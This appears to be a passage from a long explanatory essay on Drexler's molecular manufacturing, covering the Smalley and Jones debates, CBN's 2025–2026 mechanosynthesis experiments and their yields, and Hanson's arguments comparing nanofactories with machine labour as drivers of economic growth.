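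The remaining experiments would be quick, because assemblers could build the equipment fast and molecular equipment is small. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, a chapter from a later book that Drexler wrote with colleagues, contrasts spaceflight, where trying a new idea takes years or decades, with programming, where it can take minutes or hours. The chapter predicts that molecular engineering will be reasonably fast even with the first crude tools, since a chemical step can take seconds.

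Drexler's answer is convincing for molecular machines themselves. An engineer who wants to know whether a new bearing seizes up could build a million of them and look. The answer is much less convincing when the process being tested is itself slow. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia still has to wait for people to grow older, and no apparatus can speed that up. Drexler's answer therefore covers the tests that runaway technological progress would need most, but only a limited share of the tests needed to bring its benefits to people.

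### Two inventions that speed each other up

The reply about experiments also depends on assemblers to build the equipment. The fast engineer therefore depends on the assembler, and the dependence is almost as strong in the other direction in Drexler's account. He expected better computer-aided design to speed up the development of molecular tools, and those tools to make faster and cheaper computers. Faster computers would run better design software, which would design better assemblers.

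Assemblers without automated engineering let the world build its stockpile of designs all at once, but it then has to wait for human designers to produce more. That is close to Vinge's "glut of technical riches". If engineering is automated but there are no assemblers, designs pile up faster than ordinary factories can make them, and new computers still take years to reach the market. Only the combination creates a feedback loop in which machines improve the machines that improve them. Drexler's book proposes both technologies together, although he is often cited for the view that nanotechnology alone would transform everything.

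Molecular assemblers and artificial intelligence don't have to arrive together. Either could exist for years and speed up work on the other, and runaway progress would start when the second became good enough. Whichever discovery came last would look like the trigger.

### The surer forecast

Drexler considered assemblers a safer forecast than AI because assemblers, unlike AI, required no new science.

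Drexler argued from the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who drew machines that nobody could yet build. In Drexler's account, Leonardo had good grounds for believing in gears and chain drives because he understood geometry and leverage, and he could be sure that flight was possible because birds fly. Radio would have baffled him, since he knew almost nothing about electricity or magnetism. By this reasoning, a future technology deserves to be taken seriously when known laws permit it and nature already has a working example.

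According to Drexler, assemblers have both a known scientific basis and a precedent in nature, since chemists understand bonds and cells are full of molecular machines. Human-level AI has only the precedent. Brains show that matter can think, but in 1986 nobody understood the principles well enough to engineer a thinking machine, and nobody can schedule a scientific discovery.

Drexler also suggested that engineers could copy the brain's neural structure without first understanding it, just as someone can copy a clock gear by gear without knowing why it keeps time. Nanotechnology would supply tools such as the disassembler, which takes an object apart a few atoms at a time and records where everything was. Engineers could then reproduce the structure in much faster hardware. The extreme case is an upload, a working copy of one particular person's brain. On this route, assemblers come first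 and lead to AI.

So far the opposite has happened, and in late 2026 AI is far ahead while nobody has built an assembler. One reason is that Drexler's test can show whether a machine is possible but is little help in predicting how long it will take to build. In his own example, about four centuries passed between Leonardo's flying machines and the first aeroplane. He also overestimated how much theory AI would need. Neural networks learn from data, and engineers have made them very capable without a settled account of how intelligence works. This is closer to his idea of copying a brain without understanding it than to the new science he thought was missing, although engineers copied only the brain's rough outline and relied on training for the rest.

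### From floating assemblers to a factory on a desk

The assemblers Drexler described in 1986 would work in a liquid, like microbes. To make a rocket engine, an operator would grow self-replicating assemblers in one vat, reprogram them with a new tape that spread through them like a virus, and pump the milky fluid containing them into a second vat. There they would gather around a "seed" that held the plans and build the engine.

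In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler replaced most of this with a factory. The technical book followed his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which Minsky supervised. Its chapter on manufacturing covers most of what the ten-hour calculation had left out, including feedstock, waste heat, reliability and the amount of information needed to run the system.

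The design, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, produces about one kilogram of product an hour, in objects about 20 centimetres across. It starts with a solution of small organic molecules. Sorting devices select the right molecules and orient them. Mills, which repeat one operation as the work moves past on belts, join the molecules into blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across. Programmable arms then assemble these into progressively larger blocks. Each of the ten stages uses bigger and slower machines than the one before.

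The method is called convergent assembly. Drexler illustrated it with a car that robots put together from a thousand pieces, each of which smaller robots had made from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on down. Only ten levels would separate the car from its molecules. A car has around 10^28 atoms, and ten levels allow for 10^30 pieces, while nine would allow for only 10^27. Convergent assembly also deals with a problem that Drexler had noticed in 1986. A flat sheet of assembler arms, adding one layer of atoms at a time, would need more than a year to build a slab a metre thick. Speeding that up to a metre a day would produce enough heat on each square metre to cook hundreds of steaks. If the small parts are made elsewhere in the factory, most of the heat stays there.

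Blocks also help with errors. In 1991 Drexler wrote that assemblers could keep mistakes down to one in a trillion, and that large products would have "just a few atoms out of place". But a kilogram of carbon has about 50 trillion trillion atoms, so at that rate 50 trillion would be misplaced. For mature systems, Freitas and Merkle give his later figure of one in a thousand trillion. At that rate, only about one in 6,000 of the largest blocks would have a flaw, and a factory could discard those.

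Drexler gave up free-moving replicators as a manufacturing method chiefly because they were inefficient. *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, from the Foresight Institute, which he founded, explains that the first designs looked like cells because cells had served as the proof that molecular machines work. In Drexler's 1986 figures, a single arm accounts for one million of a replicator's 150 million atoms and the computer for 100 million, so every machine in the vat carries a great deal of equipment that mostly exists to serve a few arms. In a factory, many arms can share one computer, and a mill that does a single job needs hardly any instructions.

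Drexler didn't drop assemblers completely. *Nanosystems* still includes a "minimal assembler" that floats in liquid, with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, as Freitas and Merkle report. But it appears in the chapter on how to reach molecular manufacturing, as a possible step toward the factory he ultimately wants to build.

*Engines Of Creation* had also warned of runaway replicators that devour the living world, which it called "grey goo", and the public came to associate that fear with the whole subject. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario an obsolete distraction. He wrote that physical law does not forbid it, but nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering when a factory is simpler and works better. He wished he had started sooner to describe a desktop machine with a fan and rubber feet that is no more mobile than a printer. The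 fear probably did not change the design, since the factory was in print by 1992 and the worst of the publicity came around 2000.

The redesigned system can still grow exponentially. The factory weighs about a kilogram, so if it can make all of its own parts, it can make a second factory in about an hour. The list of claims that opens *Nanosystems*, reproduced in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024), gives a more cautious doubling time of under 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. Starting from one kilogram, doubling every hour gives almost 17,000 tonnes of factories after a day, while doubling every 10,000 seconds gives about 400 kilograms. Even at the slower rate, the total would pass 17,000 tonnes within a few days.

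A replicator in a vat keeps copying itself until something stops it. A desktop factory makes whatever its owner asks for, so it produces another factory only if someone supplies the chemicals and power and wants a second factory more than something to use or sell.

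## Whether an assembler can be built: the objections and the experiments of 2025 and 2026

Every version of Drexler's proposal, from the assembler in a vat to the factory on a desk, relies on mechanosynthesis, which means making a chosen bond by pushing two molecules together. If a machine can't do this reliably, nothing in the proposal can copy itself. Chemists and physicists argued for more than twenty years about whether a machine could, with few experiments to go on. Then CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported direct tests in two papers, dated December 2025 and May 2026.

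### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. In "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", a short 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he wrote that the tiny robots Drexler envisaged would never arrive.

In passages that Finney (2001) copied to a mailing list in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, Smalley explained that the electrons bonding two atoms are sensitive to every other atom nearby. A machine that inserts one atom therefore has to control its neighbours too. Smalley thought that five to fifteen atoms take part in an ordinary reaction, within a space about a nanometre across, and he imagined a separate mechanical finger for each.

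Smalley argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky, and he called both problems fundamental. They would be too fat because they are made of atoms themselves. The bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nanometres long, so the space the fingers must work in is only six or seven atoms wide, and a dozen fingertips would not fit. They would be too sticky because an atom reactive enough to bond to the product will also bond to the finger, and may come away with the finger when it pulls back.

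Drexler agreed that such fingers were impossible, but said that nobody had proposed them. He called them "Smalley fingers" in a 2003 open letter, which *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes with three other letters. His assembler would hold a reactive molecule rather than a loose atom. Bonds would keep the molecule's atoms in place, as they do in a chemist's flask, so the arm would only have to bring each molecule to the right spot.

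Freitas and Merkle added a fairly good answer to the fat fingers objection. They argued that many reactions involve just two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single finger brings the other. They noted that Ho and Lee had already done this with a microscope.

The reply about sticky fingers was less complete. Freitas and Merkle argued that the problem can't be fundamental, because ribosomes put amino acids in place and let go of them. This shows that some molecular tools can release their load, but not that a tool carrying carbon could release it onto a hard, dry surface. That depends on whether the carbon's bond to the tool breaks before its bond to the surface, which researchers would have to determine for each combination of tool and surface.

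### Does the chemistry need water?

Smalley accepted the comparison with ribosomes and wrote that an assembler could do precise chemistry if it used something like an enzyme. But enzymes work in water, he argued, so they can't build anything that water would destroy. Living things don't make silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. An assembler with the same limits could not make a laser or a fast computer memory, and Drexler's runaway depends on fast computers. An assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that Smalley said had "eluded us for centuries".

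Drexler replied that his factory would contain neither enzymes nor living cells. Chemists rely on differences in reactivity to get the right product from a flask. In the factory, positioning would keep molecules apart except where they should react, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. With suitable reactants, he expected each step to be as reliable as the switching in a digital computer. He granted that some combinations would give the wrong product, and that engineers would then have to change the conditions or build something else.

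Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions would be anything but "a very, very short list". This was the most productive point in an often bad-tempered exchange, because it replaced a yes-or-no question with one that experiments could answer. It left open how long the list needs to be. A ribosome makes every protein in the body by repeating one kind of bond, so a short list might be enough if the reactions on it were the right ones.

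By the end, Smalley had conceded that precise positional chemistry is possible in water, and Drexler had conceded that not everything can be built by positioning molecules. They still disagreed about whether positional chemistry could work without water. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reproduces a June 2004 letter in which Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion, but of none who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water.

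### Jones and the case for soft machines

The physicist Richard Jones made a more careful objection. He thought Drexler's approach broke no physical law but was a poor way to build things at the nanoscale. The contents page of IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report on the Singularity introduced his article with the misleading claim that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics". Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* points out that Jones never wrote that, and quotes his argument at length.

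Drexler reasoned that if evolution could make working machines from soft proteins, engineers should do much better with diamond. Jones replied that Drexler had overlooked the conditions in which proteins work. Inside a cell, water behaves like molasses. Its molecules constantly strike every part of a machine and make it bend and stretch, an effect called Brownian motion. Nearby surfaces stick together because of a weak attraction between molecules called the van der Waals force.

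Biological machines use random motion to carry their parts around and stickiness to help the parts assemble themselves. A rigid machine with gears has to resist both. Jones therefore expected advanced nanotechnology to be soft and to work much as cells do. He thought the economic importance of rigid machines would be "virtually nil" if they turned out to work only in a cold vacuum.

Freitas and Merkle sent a nine-point reply, and Jones answered every point on his blog, in Soft Machines' *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*. Three of the exchanges concern the machinery itself:

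- Freitas and Merkle said that a sealed housing would protect the gears. Jones answered that a medical robot has to let some molecules in and out, and that he had seen no convincing design for a port that would keep all the others out. A computer chip survives in a dusty office because only electrical signals cross its casing.
- They cited experiments in which rigid surfaces slide with almost no friction if their atoms don't line up. Jones replied that diamond is stiff in large blocks, but that parts a few nanometres wide would be "rather floppy" at room temperature. He wanted to see simulations of the friction in a complete design.
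- They said that most tiny diamond crystals keep their structure if other atoms cap the surface properly. Jones pointed to quantum simulations in which ideally capped particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across rearranged their surfaces spontaneously, even at low temperature.

They also disagreed about the lack of progress. Freitas and Merkle counted "zero years" of intense research on diamond-like nanomachines. Jones replied that both had held research jobs in the field, and that more than 1,300 papers had cited the 1990 experiment in which Don Eigler first positioned single atoms. But he granted that none of his objections proved such machines physically impossible.

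Much of Jones's case concerns robots in the human body, but either these robots or a Singularity could exist without the other. To trigger a Singularity, nanotechnology would need a factory that can make more factories, and that factory could stay in a sealed, dry box. Two of his objections apply to the factory as well. Its small parts would bend at room temperature, and it would have to take in raw molecules without letting in contaminants.

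Jones's economic objection is weaker. A reader commenting on Soft Machines' *Coming soon (or not)* argued that a factory able to make solar cells and more factories almost automatically would pay for itself even if it needed liquid helium. Jones replied that industrial processes using either liquid helium or an ultra-high vacuum are "very, very painful and expensive", and that he couldn't immediately think of one that needed both. He was right about existing industry, where people build the refrigerators and vacuum pumps. A factory that could also build that equipment would make such processes cheaper, but this assumes most of what Drexler's proposal has to prove.

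Researchers have mostly gone the way Jones expected. The first version of *Nanotechnology* (1995), a personal web page, predicted that molecular machines would turn the world upside down. According to reflections from July 2026 on the same page, even people Drexler inspired ended up on projects that were wetter, more random and more chemical than his. This is good evidence that such projects are easier than Drexler's, but weaker evidence that his approach cannot work.

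### Turning the microscope upside down

CBN's experiments use a variant of the scanning tunnelling microscope, or STM. An ordinary STM moves a sharp metal tip across a surface at a height of less than a nanometre. A voltage drives electrons across the gap by a quantum effect called tunnelling, and the current drops roughly tenfold for every tenth of a nanometre the gap widens. The microscope raises and lowers the tip to keep the current steady and records its height, which produces a map fine enough to show single atoms.

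The tip can also push atoms around or pick them up. But chemists cannot plan a reaction in which the tip is a reactant, because nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged, and the arrangement may change whenever the tip touches something.

Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by swapping the roles of the probe and the surface. Their moving probe is a small silicon pyramid, heated at 1,200 °C for five minutes to give it a clean, flat top tens of nanometres across. Tall molecules are scattered over a silicon surface beneath it. When the probe passes above one of them, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the probe's flat top.

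The team builds on the flat top, using the molecules as tools. They all have the same structure, which the team knows because its chemists made them. Moving the probe sideways brings a fresh molecule under the same spot, so the team can carry out a reaction with one molecule and inspect the result with another.

Each tool has a rigid cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom in it, and three legs that bond to the silicon below. Two carbon atoms in a line sit on top, with an iodine atom as a protective cap. A higher voltage knocks the iodine off and leaves a very reactive carbon atom. Some molecules land in the wrong position, but the team can identify the upright ones because they appear tallest in the images.

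Barrera and colleagues began by removing hydrogen atoms from the layer that covered the probe's flat top. They lined up an uncapped tool with one of the atoms, set the voltage to zero so that no current flowed, and brought the two surfaces 0.2 nanometres closer. Then they backed off, took an image, and tried again 0.05 nanometres deeper. In the example they describe in detail, the image changed after an approach of 0.35 nanometres. A new bright spot appeared where the hydrogen had been, and the tool's own imaging had also changed, as expected if the tool was now carrying the atom.

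Their calculations show why the distance matters. The hydrogen atom has about 2 electronvolts less energy on the carbon than on the silicon, so the move releases energy overall. But when the surfaces are too far apart, a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks it. The barrier shrinks and eventually disappears as the surfaces approach each other. The experiment ran at 4.4 kelvin, where typical thermal energy is about 0.0004 electronvolts, roughly 3,000 times smaller than the barrier. Moving the surfaces together drove the reaction, without heat or current.

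This worked in 27 of 28 trials, though with so few trials the true success rate could be as low as about 82%. Other laboratories had been removing hydrogen from silicon since the 1990s by firing electrons at it. The new part was removing the hydrogen mechanically, with a tool of known structure.

### Adding carbon

Removing atoms isn't enough to build anything. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of tool to add them, at 4 kelvin:

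1. Voltage pulses remove two hydrogen atoms from opposite sides of a trough between rows of silicon atoms. Two silicon atoms are now ready to bond.
2. A higher voltage removes the iodine cap from a tool, away from the building site.
3. The team centres the tool under the pair, sets the voltage to zero and closes the gap in steps of 0.05 nanometres, taking an image after each.
4. The tool's outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms.
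5. As the surfaces move apart, the bond between the carbon and the tool's germanium atom breaks. The two carbon atoms stay behind, fold over and bond to the second silicon atom as well.

The first step uses electricity, so the whole procedure isn't mechanosynthesis, although the hydrogen experiment shows that a tool could do that part too.

The fifth step is the clearest case of Smalley's sticky-finger problem. Whether the carbon stays on the silicon or leaves with the tool depends on which bond breaks. Calculations on small model molecules put the two bonds at almost the same strength, 5.20 electronvolts to the tool and 5.14 to the silicon. If anything, the carbon should have left with the tool, but in practice it nearly always stayed on the silicon. The sticky-finger problem is therefore real, but the right tool can overcome it. The calculation alone would not have shown that this tool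 could.

Drexler had published a similar idea with the 2003 letters. In his illustration, a device moves a reactive carbon group into place along a path without an energy barrier, twists it by 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds holding it, and pulls to break the other. CBN's tool works without the twist.

Cowie and colleagues then built a small structure in four stages. They placed a two-carbon unit, placed a second beside it, and used two more tools to extend each unit into a chain of four carbon atoms.

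| Stage | Carbon atoms in place | Successes | Yield | Chance of getting this far without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One two-carbon unit | 2 | 184 of 197 | 93% | 93% |
| A second unit beside it | 4 | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91% |
| First unit extended to a chain of four | 6 | 45 of 49 | 92% | 83% |
| Second unit extended too | 8 | 27 of 32 | 84% | 70% |

The last column multiplies the yields. This is valid because the team counted each yield only from attempts that began with the correct structure, but it assumes that the stages are independent. The later stages had few trials, so the true combined yield for all four stages could plausibly be between about 60% and 85%.

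Of the 351 attempts, 24 failed. In nine, the tool picked up a hydrogen atom from the surroundings. Eleven gave results that never recurred and that the team couldn't explain. In the last stage, the same wrong structure appeared repeatedly, probably because the new carbon bonded to the finished chain next to it. Smalley had warned that neighbouring atoms take part in a reaction, and here they apparently did. If crowding lowers the yield, dense structures will be harder to build than these. With 32 trials, though, some of the drop in yield may be chance.

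The team also placed nine two-carbon units, 18 carbon atoms in all, in the shape of an X. At the first stage's 93% yield, nine placements in a row would succeed about 54% of the time.

The images don't show the carbon atoms directly, so the team identifies each product by comparing its image with simulations and ruling out other structures. The match is close for the two-carbon unit. For the four-carbon chain, the simulated image includes a feature that the real one lacks, a difference Cowie and colleagues attribute to the microscope's resolution. The chain is new to science, so there is no earlier image to compare it with.

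CBN has produced a third paper, on silicon without the hydrogen layer. According to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic article from a cryonics newsletter, the original tool sometimes left its carbon on this surface and sometimes pulled out a silicon atom. The team changed the atom at the centre of the tool and shortened its legs. The new version removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, and never left carbon behind. If the account is right, chemists can choose which bond breaks by redesigning the tool, which answers Smalley's objection better than any single high yield does.

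### From ten steps to a million

A 93% yield is far too low for building a machine with a million parts, though it would please most chemists. If each step fails with probability e, the chance that N steps all succeed is (1 − e)^N. That chance is one half when e is about (ln 2)/N, or 0.693/N, so a million steps need an error rate below about one in 1.4 million to have a better than even chance of all succeeding. CBN's first stage failed about once in 15 attempts. At that rate, the chance of a perfect run drops below one half after about ten steps.

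Drexler's "minimal assembler" has about 20 million atoms. Building it two atoms at a time would take ten million steps and require an error rate of one in 14 million.

These figures assume that nobody checks the work. If the operator inspects every step, undoes any failure and tries again, a step that works 93.4% of the time takes 1.07 attempts on average. A million steps then take about 1.07 million attempts, which is little extra work. For an even chance of finishing them, the operator can miss or be unable to undo no more than about one failure in 100,000. That is still demanding, but it depends on inspection and repair rather than on the chemistry of each step.

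The team already inspects its work with inverted-mode STM, taking an image after every approach. Repair is less advanced. Biostasis describes one case from the third paper, in which the team noticed an unwanted silicon atom and removed it in a later step. A carbon unit that has bonded to the wrong neighbour would probably need its own removal tool, and trying to remove it could leave something worse.

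Drexler's factory could also discard faulty blocks. At CBN's yield, a ten-step block would come out right about half the time, and a hundred-step block about once in 900 attempts. So discarding failures works only for very small blocks unless the yield improves. At 99.9% per step, about nine in ten of the hundred-step blocks would be good. Some products could also tolerate a few misplaced atoms, which would relax all of these requirements.

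### What an assembler would still need

The experiments settle the narrowest question in the old debate by showing that a machine can make and break chosen bonds by position alone, in a vacuum and without a separate manipulator for every atom. Smalley was wrong to insist on a liquid. He may still be right that only a few reactions can be done this way, because those shown so far are removing hydrogen, removing silicon, attaching carbon to silicon and attaching carbon to carbon. Conference abstracts that Biostasis cites suggest that CBN will next try carbon groups that include hydrogen. These groups have two different ends, so the team would have to control which end attaches.

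Speed is the largest gap. Drexler assumed that each arm would perform a million operations a second. CBN's procedure is to line up a tool, approach in small steps, take an image after each step and then move on to a new tool, because each tool can deliver its carbon only once. If all this took one minute, which is probably optimistic, the minimal assembler would take 19 years to build, compared with ten seconds at Drexler's rate. Running many probes side by side would help, as would reloadable tools.

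Temperature is the next problem. The carbon structures lasted for days or weeks at 4 kelvin, but that doesn't show that they would last at room temperature, or that tools could place them accurately there. The result at 77 kelvin is encouraging because liquid nitrogen, which can cool the apparatus to that temperature, is much cheaper than liquid helium, but it is a smaller step towards room temperature than it sounds. Jones pointed out in 2008 that cooling from room temperature with liquid nitrogen only halves the size of thermal vibrations, since the size depends on the square root of the temperature. By the same rule, warming from 4 kelvin to 77 would make the vibrations about four times as large, but the actual increase is smaller because quantum effects keep atoms moving even near absolute zero.

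The products are also nearly flat. The longest carbon chain has four atoms and lies across a trough in the silicon. A gear or an arm needs branches, rings and stacked layers of atoms, and the tool has to reach each site without reacting with anything it passes.

CBN isn't the only group working on this kind of chemistry. The US Department of Energy's *A Radical Tool for 3D Atomically Precise Sculpting* describes a project that James Gimzewski began at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2018. The plan was to use a molecule fixed to a surface to pull defect atoms off a microscope tip, which is much the same inversion. Cowie and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Gimzewski and others on moving single gold atoms with a reactive carbon molecule. But Biostasis still lists independent replication among the open questions. Replication would be especially valuable here because Freitas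 and Merkle, who co-authored the CBN papers, have argued for assemblers for decades.

Proponents' past predictions of dates are a reason for caution. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle noted that 45 years had separated the first hand-operated mechanical replicator, a set of wooden blocks from 1957, from the first fully automatic one in 2002. Adding 45 years to the early 1970s, when researchers put together a living amoeba by hand from the parts of others, suggested a first assembler between 2015 and 2019. Drexler had ended his open letter with a remark of Smalley's that both sides could use: when scientists say something is possible, they probably underestimate how long it will take, and when they say it is impossible, they are probably wrong.

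The last requirement is the one that would make an assembler a trigger. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) stressed that molecular manufacturing takes more than chemistry, and that a single tiny fabricator cannot make anything large. A factory also needs power, control, a way to join small parts into bigger ones, and enough spare capacity to survive breakdowns. CBN's apparatus is a laboratory microscope with a helium cryostat, a vacuum system and a large staff, and its output is a few carbon atoms on a piece of silicon. None of that output helps to build the next tool or microscope. Better yields would make the process more useful, but it will not become self-reinforcing until its products can do some of the building.

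## Cheap goods or cheap labour: the economic comparison

Hanson has argued since the 1990s that even if the chemistry works and someone sells a factory that can build almost anything from simple molecules, economic growth would speed up much less than Drexler's readers expect. He argues that machines able to do human work would speed it up much more. He draws on the history of growth and on current spending patterns.

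### Two jumps in the growth rate

Hanson's 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum describes economic history as a few long eras of steady growth, with abrupt jumps between them.

| Era | What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | population | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | population and output | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | output | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

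Hanson wrote that if another jump of this size came, the world economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". His own figures give slower doubling times, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). Even doubling every three months would make the economy 16 times as large in a year.

His dates are even less precise. Since the two earlier eras lasted nine and seven doublings, he thought a jump might already be overdue. But he said the industrial era might instead last 16 doublings, the number he gave for the growth of animal brains, which would put the jump at around 2075. At 15 years each, the six remaining doublings would take until the late 2090s.

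Two jumps are very few to generalise from, and the figures for hunters rest on rough guesses about ancient populations. Hanson thought it foolish either to ignore the pattern or to expect with any confidence that it would continue. No jump is visible yet in American data. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, business output grew 2.7% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, a rate at which it doubles in about 26 years.

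### What free manufacturing would save

The pattern doesn't identify the cause of the next jump, so Hanson looked for it by elimination. Improving one part of a system brings smaller and smaller gains to the whole, so he ruled out any invention that affects only a small sector. He dismissed radical nanotechnology for this reason, because it would do "no more than dramatically lower the cost of capital for manufacturing". He wrote that manufacturing was less than 10% of the American economy. About two-thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages, and much of the rest paid for labour indirectly. He therefore expected the jump to come from something that replaced or greatly improved human labour.

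Hanson calculated the nanotechnology figure in a July 2000 mailing-list message. He estimated that manufacturing made up about 17% of the economy and that about 20% of income went to physical capital, such as machines and buildings. Multiplying the two gives roughly 3.5%, so making all factory equipment free would be worth about one year's economic growth. Hanson (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, reached a similar answer from the price of consumer goods. Manufacturing accounted for about 15% of that price, and equipment for only a third of that share.

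Newer official figures are lower for both manufacturing and labour. FRED's *Value Added by Industry* (2026) puts manufacturing at 10.2% of American output in early 2021. Labour's share of business output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024) reports that productivity has outgrown labour income internationally too, so the decline isn't only American.

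If making something free removes a share c of all costs, the same money buys 1/(1 − c) times as much. The table applies this formula to the newer figures and keeps Hanson's 20% for equipment. The manufacturing and labour shares come from slightly different totals, so the results are approximate.

| What becomes free | Share of costs | Gain in what the same money buys | Equivalent growth at 2.7% a year |
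|---|---|---|---|
| Factory equipment | 2% | 2% | 9 months |
| All manufacturing | 10.2% | 11% | 4 years |
| All labour | 53% | 113% | 28 years |

Free labour would have a much larger economic effect than cheap goods, as Hanson said. But a one-time gain equal to 28 years of growth is hardly a Singularity. Cost shares can be used to rank the two inventions, but not to show that either would start runaway growth.

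### Where the comparison fails

John Clark, who was on the same mailing list, objected that Hanson had defined manufacturing too narrowly. He argued that farming is manufacturing if a machine can make food. Much transport would become unnecessary if people made things where they needed them, and so would most repair work if replacing a broken object cost almost nothing. Hanson replied that by nanotechnology he meant only a set of very precise factories, which somebody would still have to work out how to use. He said Clark's version also served dinner and cut hair, and asked why not request that "as long as Santa's around giving stuff out".

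The joke is fair about haircuts, but Hanson later accepted some of the rest. In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, he started with atomic precision and added one assumption at a time. If general-purpose plants became small, automatic and common in homes, most of the cost of transport and production labour would disappear. Energy, raw materials, waste disposal, design, marketing and regulation would still cost money. The plants would be nearly free to use only if they were so cheap that they usually sat idle, as home computers do. The 2% in the table therefore applies to an early form of nanotechnology, and a desktop factory like the one Drexler proposed would save much more.

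Cost shares also cover only products already on sale. Making all calculating machines free in 1940 would have saved very little, and the size of that saving would not have predicted the value of the smartphone. Some of the most valuable products of molecular manufacturing might be things that nobody can make today.

The formula behind the labour figure assumes that everything else expands to match the supply of free workers, which would take time and investment. Free workers can't double output without extra machines or land. The formula also describes buyers as a group, and people who live on wages might have much less to spend.

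Manufacturing's share of this year's output leaves out feedback, which is the most serious omission. Manufacturing produces the machines that factories use, so a cheaper factory today can mean more factories later.

### Why machine workers could change the growth rate

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson assumes that investors fund the best projects first and stop when the next one isn't worth the money. In his model, a technology starts explosive growth only if it greatly raises the return on the worst project that still gets funded. To do that, it must improve almost every kind of capital, from machines and land to skills and distribution, because the kinds that don't improve become bottlenecks. Nearly free electricity, for example, would have little immediate effect, because consumers pay mostly for delivery.

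Hanson found it hard to see how any single invention could meet this condition, but by 2008 he had a candidate in a machine that could replace human labour. Almost every project uses human labour, so such a machine would raise returns almost everywhere.

Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without causing explosive growth. To explain why, Hanson compared tasks to a landscape where the sea covers those that machines do better than people, and rises as machines improve. So far this has mostly raised wages, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, ruined saddle makers but made car designers worth more. But if much of the remaining land is a flat plateau, a small further rise would flood a huge number of jobs at once.

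Hanson expected such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were uploads, because copies of human brains would be roughly as good as people at most tasks. Growth would then speed up for three reasons. Making a machine worker takes much less time than raising and educating a person, which alone might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so machine workers would keep getting cheaper. A faster-growing economy would also spend more on improving computers.

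Hanson's argument requires only large numbers of ordinary machine minds, not machines that are more intelligent than people or that improve themselves. He expected growth to speed up across the whole economy, a view he and Yudkowsky debated at length later in 2008.

### A factory that copies itself

A simple model shows how machine labour and nanotechnology fit together. Let T be the copying time, the number of years one factory needs to produce everything required for a second, including the robots and a share of the mines and power stations. Owners put a fraction s of output into new factories, and a fraction d of the factories wears out each year. The number of factories then grows at the rate

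g = s/T − d

and doubles every 0.69/g years. With 10% wearing out each year, the doubling times are:

| Copying time | All output reinvested | Half reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 months | 21 months |
| 3 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 1 week | 5 days | 10 days |

(The doubling time can be shorter than the copying time because the model puts each new piece of equipment to work immediately.)

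Now suppose that every factory needs a hundred human workers. Once everyone has a job, any additional factory would stand empty, and without better methods output could grow only as fast as the workforce. American working hours have grown 0.4% a year since late 2019. At that rate, output would take more than 170 years to double, even if the copying time fell from a year to a week.

If the factory can also make its own workers, growth is limited by how long the factory takes to copy itself. AI with robot bodies removes the shortage of labour and nanotechnology shortens the copying time, so the fastest growth needs both. Robots without nanotechnology could still double output every year or so, but very fast factories that depend on people would soon run out of staff.

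But self-copying doesn't always require intelligence or workers, as bacteria show. A nanofactory that ran itself and could build equipment to collect its own materials and energy would remove much of the labour limit without human-level AI. Drexler's desktop factory would remove less of it, because it depends on its owner for supplies.

The model also leaves out new ideas. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains how the standard theory of growth adds them. Doubling all the machines and workers should double output, since people can set up a second copy of everything. But it also doubles the resources for research, and everyone can use a new idea at once. If machines are the workers, each doubling could make the next one quicker, unless new ideas become harder to find at the same rate.

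### From robot factories to nanofactories

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) puts real data into this kind of model, using US government tables that show what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and what buildings and equipment it uses. Von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand, by finding the mix of industries in which all of them can grow at the same rate and each produces just what the others need.

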